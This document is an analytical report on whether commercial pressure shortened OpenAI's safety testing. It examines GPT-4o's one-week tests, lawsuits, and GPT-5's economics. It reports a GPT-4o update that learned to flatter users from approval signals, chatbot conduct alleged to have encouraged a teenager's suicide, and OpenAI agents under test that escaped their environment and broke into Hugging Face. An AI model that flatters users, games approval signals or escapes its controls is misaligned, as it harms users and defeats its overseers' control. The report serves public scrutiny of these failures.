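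The Washington Post reported the shortened tests in July 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. One of the three said the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process."

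The tests were part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks such as help with making biological weapons. In that policy, OpenAI said it would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until new safeguards had brought the score back down. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it.

A representative of the preparedness team confirmed to the Post that the tests took one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough. In April, he and company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results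 and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time to do so.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. That week was only part of the testing. According to OpenAI, more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o, and the company used weaknesses in early versions to design tests for later ones.

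An OpenAI representative confirmed the central fact, so this is unusually good evidence that a launch date limited the time for safety work, but it is weaker evidence that the model was unsafe. The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, and under the fallback plan a bad result could still have changed which version OpenAI released. The clearest loss was that the advisory group had less time to think about the results.

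William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February 2024, so he was describing earlier products. Witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit also testified about reviews that OpenAI skipped in 2022 and 2023.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for its new models. Eight people, OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally took "several months", according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. Some researchers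 said the company no longer tested rigorously for certain risks, including help with biological weapons.

When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. That policy covers what to test for, so it doesn't address the complaint about how much time testers get.

The Financial Times had more sources than the Post, but its comparison with GPT-4 overstates how much testing time shrank. The months spent on GPT-4 included safety research and retraining the model to refuse dangerous requests, while the testers who later had days were only evaluating models. A fairer comparison would count the days testers had with a nearly finished version of each model. OpenAI made that comparison harder in the same month by releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card.

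Testing probably got shorter partly because companies released models more often. If a company spent six months testing each new version, one after another, it could release only two a year. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o alone in the model's first year.

### The promise of 20% of compute

A lab rushing to release models can also leave its safety researchers short of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than humans. OpenAI promised this research 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, within days of GPT-4o's launch.

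Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder. Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI later moved the team's members to other parts of the company.

Leike led the team that was supposed to receive the compute, so he was in a good position to know that it was short. But he didn't say how much the team got, and OpenAI had given itself four years to provide the compute, so a shortage in the first year doesn't prove that it broke its promise. Sutskever's departure adds little evidence, because he had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and, according to the Post, had been absent from the company since Altman's return.

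On July 22, 2024, a group of senators asked Altman what OpenAI was doing to meet its public commitments on safety, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). Ten days later Altman posted, as Dataconomy reported, that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise from the previous July, but it differed in two ways:

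- The original promise was for research on controlling very capable AI. "Safety efforts" could also include product testing and filtering harmful content, which OpenAI needs in order to sell ChatGPT at all.
- The original promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, whereas Altman's wording could mean a fifth of everything the company has.

The second difference is large because OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its capacity grew as fast, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be less than 1% of its capacity three years later. Altman's version could therefore provide far more compute overall but less for the research that the original promise covered. He didn't say how much compute safety work had received so far.

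### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company withdrew the update within days and published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

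The problem arose during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, the training system scores them, and the model learns to write more answers like those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them.

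The numbers in the example below are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones. A frank answer scores better on the main signal, but worse than a flattering one on user approval.

| | Main signal | User approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Giving approval more weight shifts training from favoring frank answers to favoring flattery, even though the main signal hasn't changed. OpenAI thinks something like this happened. Its early assessment was that several changes that had looked beneficial individually combined to weaken the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may have worsened the effect in some cases.

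OpenAI checked the update before release in several ways:

| Check | What it involves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Experienced staff talk to the model at length | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No test measured sycophancy |

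OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. The expert testers didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The measurements looked good, and OpenAI released the update despite these vague doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

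By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and users like the new version. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had said little about this update because it expected the changes to be subtle, so it also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

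OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor. The company overruled a warning before release, so the failure was mainly one of judgment, and more days of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. Commercial pressure may still have played a part, since a company that sells subscriptions has good reason to trust evidence that users like a product. OpenAI chose what to include in this account of its own mistake, but it had little reason to invent the admission that it released the update despite staff doubts.

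### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI and Altman had released an unsafe chatbot too early in order to beat their competitors.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. It blames both OpenAI's rush to release the model and its wish to keep users engaged.

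The complaint alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14, and moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13. It also alleges that he overruled safety staff who asked for more time, so OpenAI compressed months of planned tests into one week. The family is also suing investors who, it alleges, pressed OpenAI to release the model sooner. If the family could prove this, it would be direct evidence that investors weakened safety work, but the complaint doesn't identify the investors.

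Much of the evidence cited for haste comes from the Post's article. It confirms the single week of testing and the early party, but doesn't mention Google's event, say that Altman overruled anyone or say how long the tests should have taken. The complaint also attributes Sutskever's resignation to the rushed launch, although he had been absent for months. The tests that OpenAI shortened were for catastrophic risks, such as whether GPT-4o could help someone make a biological weapon, so more time for them would not have shown how it treated a suicidal teenager.

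The complaint has better evidence that OpenAI chose the wrong kind of test. It cites the system card for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and included new results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations with several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions before releasing GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged that August that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Microsoft had discovered a similar weakness in Bing Chat in February 2023, so OpenAI had reason to test long conversations well before it released GPT-4o.

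On engagement, the complaint cites changes in OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required the chatbot to refuse requests for content that promoted self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI published new guidelines that said the chatbot should give distressed users space to feel heard and "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day that January to more than 300 a day by April.

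Edelson told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards to "prioritize engagement". The published rules show that the safeguards changed, but not that engagement was the reason. The new guidelines also required the chatbot to avoid encouraging self-harm, urge users to seek support and give them crisis resources. OpenAI may have thought that a flat refusal would leave a person in crisis with no help. An internal message or usage target linked to the change would be much better evidence of a commercial motive.

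OpenAI initially expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. The family has asked for a jury trial. According to TIME, the family's lawyers will have to prove at trial that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

### The other private suits

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one court could handle the questions they share, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In most of them, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT is a defective product, that OpenAI was negligent, or both.

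Several lawsuits repeat the allegation of haste. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks accuses OpenAI of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". He says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman feared OpenAI was falling behind, overruled his safety team and cut months of tests to a week. It also quotes the remark about the launch party that the Post published. The Carrier and Raine complaints therefore partly share a source, so the number of suits is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence of haste.

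Other plaintiffs emphasize engagement more. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, sued that October. He alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted to deepen his son's engagement, and that it didn't end the conversation or alert emergency services when the boy wrote about suicide. Habib died a year after the flattering update, so if the allegations are true, the changes OpenAI promised in 2025 didn't solve the wider problem.

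OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but liability for a service generally depends on whether the company took reasonable care. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families will have to rely more on negligence, and how thoroughly the company tested its models could matter more to the outcome.

OpenAI is also fighting cases outside the San Francisco group. In a Florida suit over a mass shooting at a university, it argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself is going ahead alongside a state case about the same deaths (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

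These claims about haste remain allegations. The lawsuits could produce better evidence than the press reports they cite, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Records of when OpenAI chose the launch date, who asked for more time and what the tests found would answer most of the open questions about GPT-4o.

### Florida and eight other states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It blamed the harms on the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and negligence, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes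 all the complaint's other allegations on "information and belief", a legal phrase for allegations that a plaintiff believes but can't vouch for firsthand.

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The suits are therefore closer to one set of allegations filed in eight courts than to the results of independent investigations.

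The states' main allegation is that OpenAI told people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also allege that the company did too little safety testing between releases, and they cite whistleblowers and its own internal watchdogs as evidence that it should have known of the dangers. They say OpenAI did not keep the 20% promise, which they list among the measures that made the company look safer than it was.

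They also treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to manipulate users and make them dependent, much as states have accused social media companies of doing. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the company withdrew the April 2025 update within days even though users in its trial had liked it, which is some evidence against deliberate manipulation. It is weaker evidence about the milder flattery that the states see in other versions.

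Deception claims could affect labs' incentives differently from negligence claims, because a company can avoid misleading customers about its tests by promising less instead of testing more. If the states win mainly on deception, labs might only become more careful about what they say.

Bernard and Hendrix report that OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Courts in nine states, including Florida, are now due to consider many of the same claims separately.

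### California's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out while the company was testing them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the incident the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately tested models without the safeguards it uses on its public models, missed signs in the weeks before the incident that agents had escaped the test environment, and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

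The state cites OpenAI's admission to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Because the number comes from OpenAI itself, it is better evidence than an anonymous remark, although it doesn't show how serious each incident was. There is less evidence that OpenAI was motivated by speed. Weak security could result from haste or from misjudging what the models could do, and the opening pages of the complaint cite no decision in which OpenAI rejected a specific safeguard to save time.

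OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out his company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state says OpenAI mostly gave it public information and redacted documents.

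California is suing OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay any money it obtained improperly, and give up the profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A single defendant would need 240,000 violations to owe $600 million, the cost of a month's delay in the earlier hypothetical. Restrictions on how OpenAI develops its models, or the loss of its profits, could matter much more than the penalties. The case is a few weeks old, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

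### Whether less testing time means less safety

The effect of a shorter test period depends on what the tests cover. Suppose testers have a 5% chance of finding a particular fault on any given day. They then have a 30% chance of finding it within a week and a 79% chance within 30 days. If automated tests let them do four days' work in one, their chance within a week rises to 76%, close to the 30-day figure. But if none of the tests covers the fault, they have no chance of finding it, however long they take.

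By this reasoning, cutting testing from months to days is less alarming for tests that a computer can run. Asking a model 10,000 prepared questions takes little time, and a lab can repeat the test for every new version. Automation saves less time on work that depends on people, such as recruiting experts to attempt a dangerous task with the model's help or looking for a kind of misbehavior that nobody has thought of. People also need time to interpret results and fix what they find. OpenAI's preparedness team could book its evaluators in advance, but the Safety Advisory Group would still need time to think.

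Testing time is also a poor measure of outcomes. GPT-4o passed its catastrophic-risk tests in a week, but the lawsuits over it concern a different kind of harm. The flattering update passed its measured tests and failed because OpenAI had no test for flattery and discounted its experts' judgment. The agents in California's case did damage during OpenAI's testing, before any release. Longer testing could have increased the damage unless OpenAI had first secured the test environment.

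Altman has defended releasing models before they are fully understood. At a TED event in April 2025, he said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". The sycophantic update partly supports this argument, since public use exposed in two days a fault that the company's own checks had missed. But many users had not agreed to test anything. A trial with volunteers, which OpenAI later proposed, might have found the same fault with far less risk, though it would have delayed the release.

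Evidence on testing time is much scarcer for 2026. California's SB 53 requires a summary of outside evaluators' work but sets no minimum time for that work. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident gave outsiders a detailed view of OpenAI's agents, but only after the harm had happened, so it isn't evidence of how long evaluators get before a release.

Two labs took precautions that summer that don't fit a steady decline in caution. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because it feared that hackers could use it to overwhelm human defenders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic, which had disclosed breaches of its own on July 30, said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's delay was the greater commercial sacrifice because it moved a release date, which the shortened tests of GPT-4o were never likely to do. Anthropic's pause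 reduced the danger from testing itself, but if the pause lasted, the company would know less about what its next model could do.

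## 2025: Whether GPT-5 earned back its cost

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on December 11. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in those 127 days the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the launch. This rough estimate gives an idea of how much money a lab could lose by testing a model for another week.

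### Revenue and running costs

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so Sevilla and colleagues counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, including older models such as GPT-4o. They treated GPT-5.1, which came out in November, as part of GPT-5, but counted GPT-5.2 as a new model because it had more recent knowledge and apparently a new architecture. The figures below come from their March 2026 revision, which raised the estimate of inference costs and lowered the estimate of marketing costs.

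| August 7 to December 11, 2025 | Billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | Just over $1 billion in July, rising to about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year |
| Inference | 4.3 | A share of the year's inference bill, plus $0.2 billion for servers and networking |
| Staff | 1.2 | 40% of pay and stock awards, the same share as for compute |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 | Reported 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
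| Legal, offices and administration | 0.2 | 1.6 to 2 times the 2024 level |

The inference figure matters most. OpenAI earned about $13.1 billion in 2025 at a reported gross margin of 33%, so it spent about $8.8 billion on inference. It earned 47% of that revenue during GPT-5's period, so Sevilla and colleagues assigned the same share of the inference spending to that period. This assumes that OpenAI's margin was constant all year, so the estimate can't show whether GPT-5 was cheaper or more expensive to run than earlier models.

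To test how much such assumptions matter, they repeated the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. The median gross margin was 30%, with a 90% range of 25% to 45%. After subtracting the costs of staff, marketing and administration, the median was a loss of 5% of revenue, with a range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. OpenAI therefore roughly broke even on running its models, before counting R&D.

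OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly about 20%, or $1.2 billion for the period. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out because it divides the income between two companies and has little to do with the cost of running a model.

### The R&D bill

They estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025: $8.3 billion on compute, $4.6 billion on staff, $1 billion on data, and the rest on other computing costs and offices. They count as GPT-5's share the R&D spending between April 16, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, and the day GPT-5 came out. By their calculation, that was 35% of the year's total, or a little over $5 billion.

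That share looks slightly high. If spending grew 2.3-fold over the year, as they assume, those 113 days would account for about 29% of the year's total, or $4.3 billion. GPT-5's gross profit would still be less than half its R&D cost.

### How long GPT-5 needed, and what a week was worth

With $6 billion of revenue in 127 days and an R&D cost of $5 billion, the time GPT-5 needed to pay for itself depends on the margin:

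| Gross margin | Gross profit in 127 days | Gross profit per week | Time to earn back $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.5 billion | $83 million | 13.9 months |
| 33% | $2 billion | $110 million | 10.4 months |
| 45% | $2.7 billion | $149 million | 7.7 months |

GPT-5 lasted just over four months, so even the most favorable margin in the range would have left it well short.

The $110 million a week is an upper limit on the income OpenAI would have lost by launching GPT-5 a week later, because customers would have kept paying for ChatGPT and the older models. In July, before GPT-5 launched, OpenAI already had revenue of about $1 billion a month, which at the same margin is a gross profit of about $77 million a week. The difference is $33 million, and even that includes some growth that would have happened without GPT-5. A delay could cost more only if it drove customers away permanently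 or deterred investors.

On these numbers, another week of testing would have cost OpenAI at most about 2% of what it had spent developing GPT-5. A month would have cost at most $480 million, and more likely under $150 million, compared with $600 million for the hypothetical lab whose new model is much more profitable than its old one. A short delay would have cost OpenAI some money, but little for a company of its size. OpenAI's behavior that December suggests its executives worried more about losing the lead than about losing a few weeks of income.

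### Gemini 3 and the code red

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025. It passed OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same question. On December 1 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

OpenAI postponed moneymaking plans, including advertising and a larger shopping service, according to Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*. A former OpenAI researcher told them that if Google's models became better, this would "kill" OpenAI's business of selling model access to developers, and that Google might also give Gemini away. Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI had declared code reds before, and its research chief, Mark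 Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used them to focus staff on a single goal.

The most worrying part of the memo for safety was Altman's call to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", quoted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2025). He gave topping LM Arena as an example of the goal. User signals record which answers people prefer, and OpenAI had partly blamed one of them, the thumbs-up button, for making ChatGPT sycophantic that April. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, some staff had warned early on that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because users liked the results.

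The Journal reported that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The article shows OpenAI responding to a competitor by relying more on a training method that it knew could harm users. That comes closer to indicating a commercial motive than anything in OpenAI's own account of the April update, though the article doesn't show that the code red made any model more sycophantic.

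OpenAI's income didn't immediately fall when Gemini 3 took the technical lead from GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that its revenue rose from about $1.7 billion in December 2025 to $2.1 billion in February 2026. OpenAI chose when to replace GPT-5, which might have kept earning money for some time if the company had left it in place.

### Whether OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward

GPT-5.1 came out 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 followed 29 days later. On December 5, Tom Warren (2025) reported in The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in the month but had moved the date up to December 9 because of pressure from competitors. He cited sources familiar with the plans and noted that OpenAI's release dates often change because of technical problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements. The model came out on December 11.

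The Journal reported separately that executives had overruled some employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2. The employees had asked for more time to improve the model, according to people familiar with the matter. The article doesn't say whether they wanted to improve its safety.

OpenAI disputed that it had rushed. Fidji Simo, who runs its products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", and that OpenAI had worked on the model for many months. Selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean a working version existed before the code red. Simo also said the model was safer than its predecessors on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

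Simo's and Warren's accounts don't contradict each other much, since a company can spend months on a model and still bring its launch forward by a week or two. According to *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), Altman also promised in his memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week, so OpenAI had settled on roughly that date by December 1. If it did move the launch, it probably decided to do so before the code red or at the same time. The reports are good evidence that competition affected the date, though they rely on unnamed sources. They contain no evidence that OpenAI shortened a safety test.

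That month, OpenAI postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT from December to early 2026 because it was still working on how to tell teenagers from adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). It was therefore willing to delay a side feature until it had a safeguard, even as it hurried its main model.

GPT-5.2 helped OpenAI catch up. On OpenAI's own test of professional work, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 38.8% for GPT-5. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reported that GPT-5.2 tied Gemini 3 Pro at 62 points on an independent index of coding ability.

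### Objections to the estimate

Much of the work on GPT-5 will also help OpenAI build later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 exaggerates the loss. But the estimate leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 relied on, including work on the reasoning model o1. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which effect is larger.

The starting date for R&D is also arbitrary, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. At a rate of $5 billion per 113 days, GPT-5's gross profit of $2 billion would pay for only about 45 days of R&D. GPT-5 therefore looks profitable only if OpenAI developed it in about a month and a half, or if most of the R&D spending in the 113 days belongs to other models.

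How the cost of free users is classified makes a bigger difference. Serving them took 40 to 50% of inference compute, which a company could reasonably count as advertising. Excluding that cost, GPT-5's gross profit would have been between $3.6 billion and $4 billion, still below $5 billion but close to the lower R&D figure of $4.3 billion. OpenAI would still have to pay to serve those users, so the classification affects whether GPT-5 appears to have earned back its cost more than it affects the company's finances.

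Sevilla and colleagues also tried counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same model. This raised the total gross profit to about $4 billion by early March 2026. Adding two more months of R&D for GPT-5.2 brought the cost to more than $7 billion. They thought the combined models might break even after another three months. At February's rate of about $700 million a month, earning the remaining $3 billion would take a little over four months. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so GPT-5.2 may not have had that long as the leading model.

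OpenAI's growth is the strongest reason not to read the estimate as a sign of failure. Its revenue was roughly tripling each year, and investors often accept early losses from companies that grow quickly. Uber, for example, lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, 2023. Advertising could also bring OpenAI between $2 billion and $15 billion a year without any new users. But OpenAI's costs were growing just as fast as its revenue, and if both triple, so does the loss. Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025.

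### Why the cost lies in research

People often describe the cost of a model as the cost of its final training run, the one that produces the version customers use. That run is usually a small part of the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
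| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released. The shares are uncertain, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Still, all three companies, despite their very different sizes, spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final training runs.

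GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

New methods of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, explain the difference. In Epoch's rough illustration, a lab using the older methods might spend $200 million on the first stage and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on the first stage and the same $2 million on post-training. But finding and tuning such methods takes many experiments, and Epoch thinks that applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI too long while Anthropic was ahead in coding. If so, competition affected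 the kind of model OpenAI built as well as its release date, though OpenAI has not confirmed Epoch's inference.

Anthropic's models fit the same pattern. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), where a commenter noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most."

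Denain and Wu's method gives a rough idea of what 10²⁶ operations cost:

cost = operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × share of capacity used × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

If a chip can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, runs at 25% of capacity and costs $2 an hour, the run takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs $225 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a model that needed a lot of it would cost more, and Anthropic uses different chips. But Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for R&D, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A $225 million run would be at most about 5% of the R&D portion.

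Labs need so many experiments because researchers can't tell in advance which of their ideas will work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labor⁰·⁵⁵ × (R&D compute)⁰·⁴⁵

If a lab doubles its compute but not its research labor, it progresses about 37% faster. A lab that wants to keep up with its rivals therefore has to keep buying compute for experiments, whether or not it has a model ready to sell. Delaying a finished model by a month wouldn't stop the experiments, but it would reduce the income that pays for them.

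California's SB 53 uses the same figure as Kaplan, 10²⁶ operations, to define the models it covers. A lab can apparently advance the frontier with a model below that threshold, and it would then probably not have to publish the risk assessment the law requires with each new frontier model.

### Open-weight models

If most of the cost of a frontier model lies in finding out what works, a company that learns this from others can build a similar model for much less. Denain and Wu list several ways to do so, from reading published research to training on the leading model's answers (distillation). Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Companies that learn from others should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. The evidence from company accounts is mixed, since MiniMax spends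 a larger share on final runs but Z.ai doesn't.

Many of these followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that open models small enough to run on a personal computer were less than a year behind the frontier. It concluded that a lab would struggle to keep a market advantage unless it kept building better models or offered better services around them. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality".

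An open-weight model can shorten a closed model's profitable life without overtaking it. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition pushes its price toward the cost of inference. The $3 billion model in the earlier example, with revenue of $1 billion a month and a 50% margin, earns back its cost in six months. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after three months and forces the closed model's maker to cut prices by a quarter to keep the same customers, monthly gross profit falls from $500 million to $250 million, and the closed model takes nine months to earn back its cost.

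GPT-5 needed more than ten months to earn back its cost, perhaps long enough for open-weight models to catch up with it. But Gemini 3, a closed model, ended its lead, and OpenAI's revenue kept growing while open-weight models improved. Many customers evidently pay for the best model available, or for the products built around it, and don't switch as soon as a cheaper model matches the previous best.

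A delay also shortens a lab's lead over a competitor like Google more than its lead over one that relies on distillation. Google would have released Gemini 3 in November whatever OpenAI did, so each week that OpenAI held GPT-5 back would have shortened its lead by a week. A company that relies on distillation can't start copying a model until it has access to it, so if a lab delays a release by a month to run more tests, the copy is delayed by about a month too.

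## 2023–2026: Safety policies that came to depend on competitors

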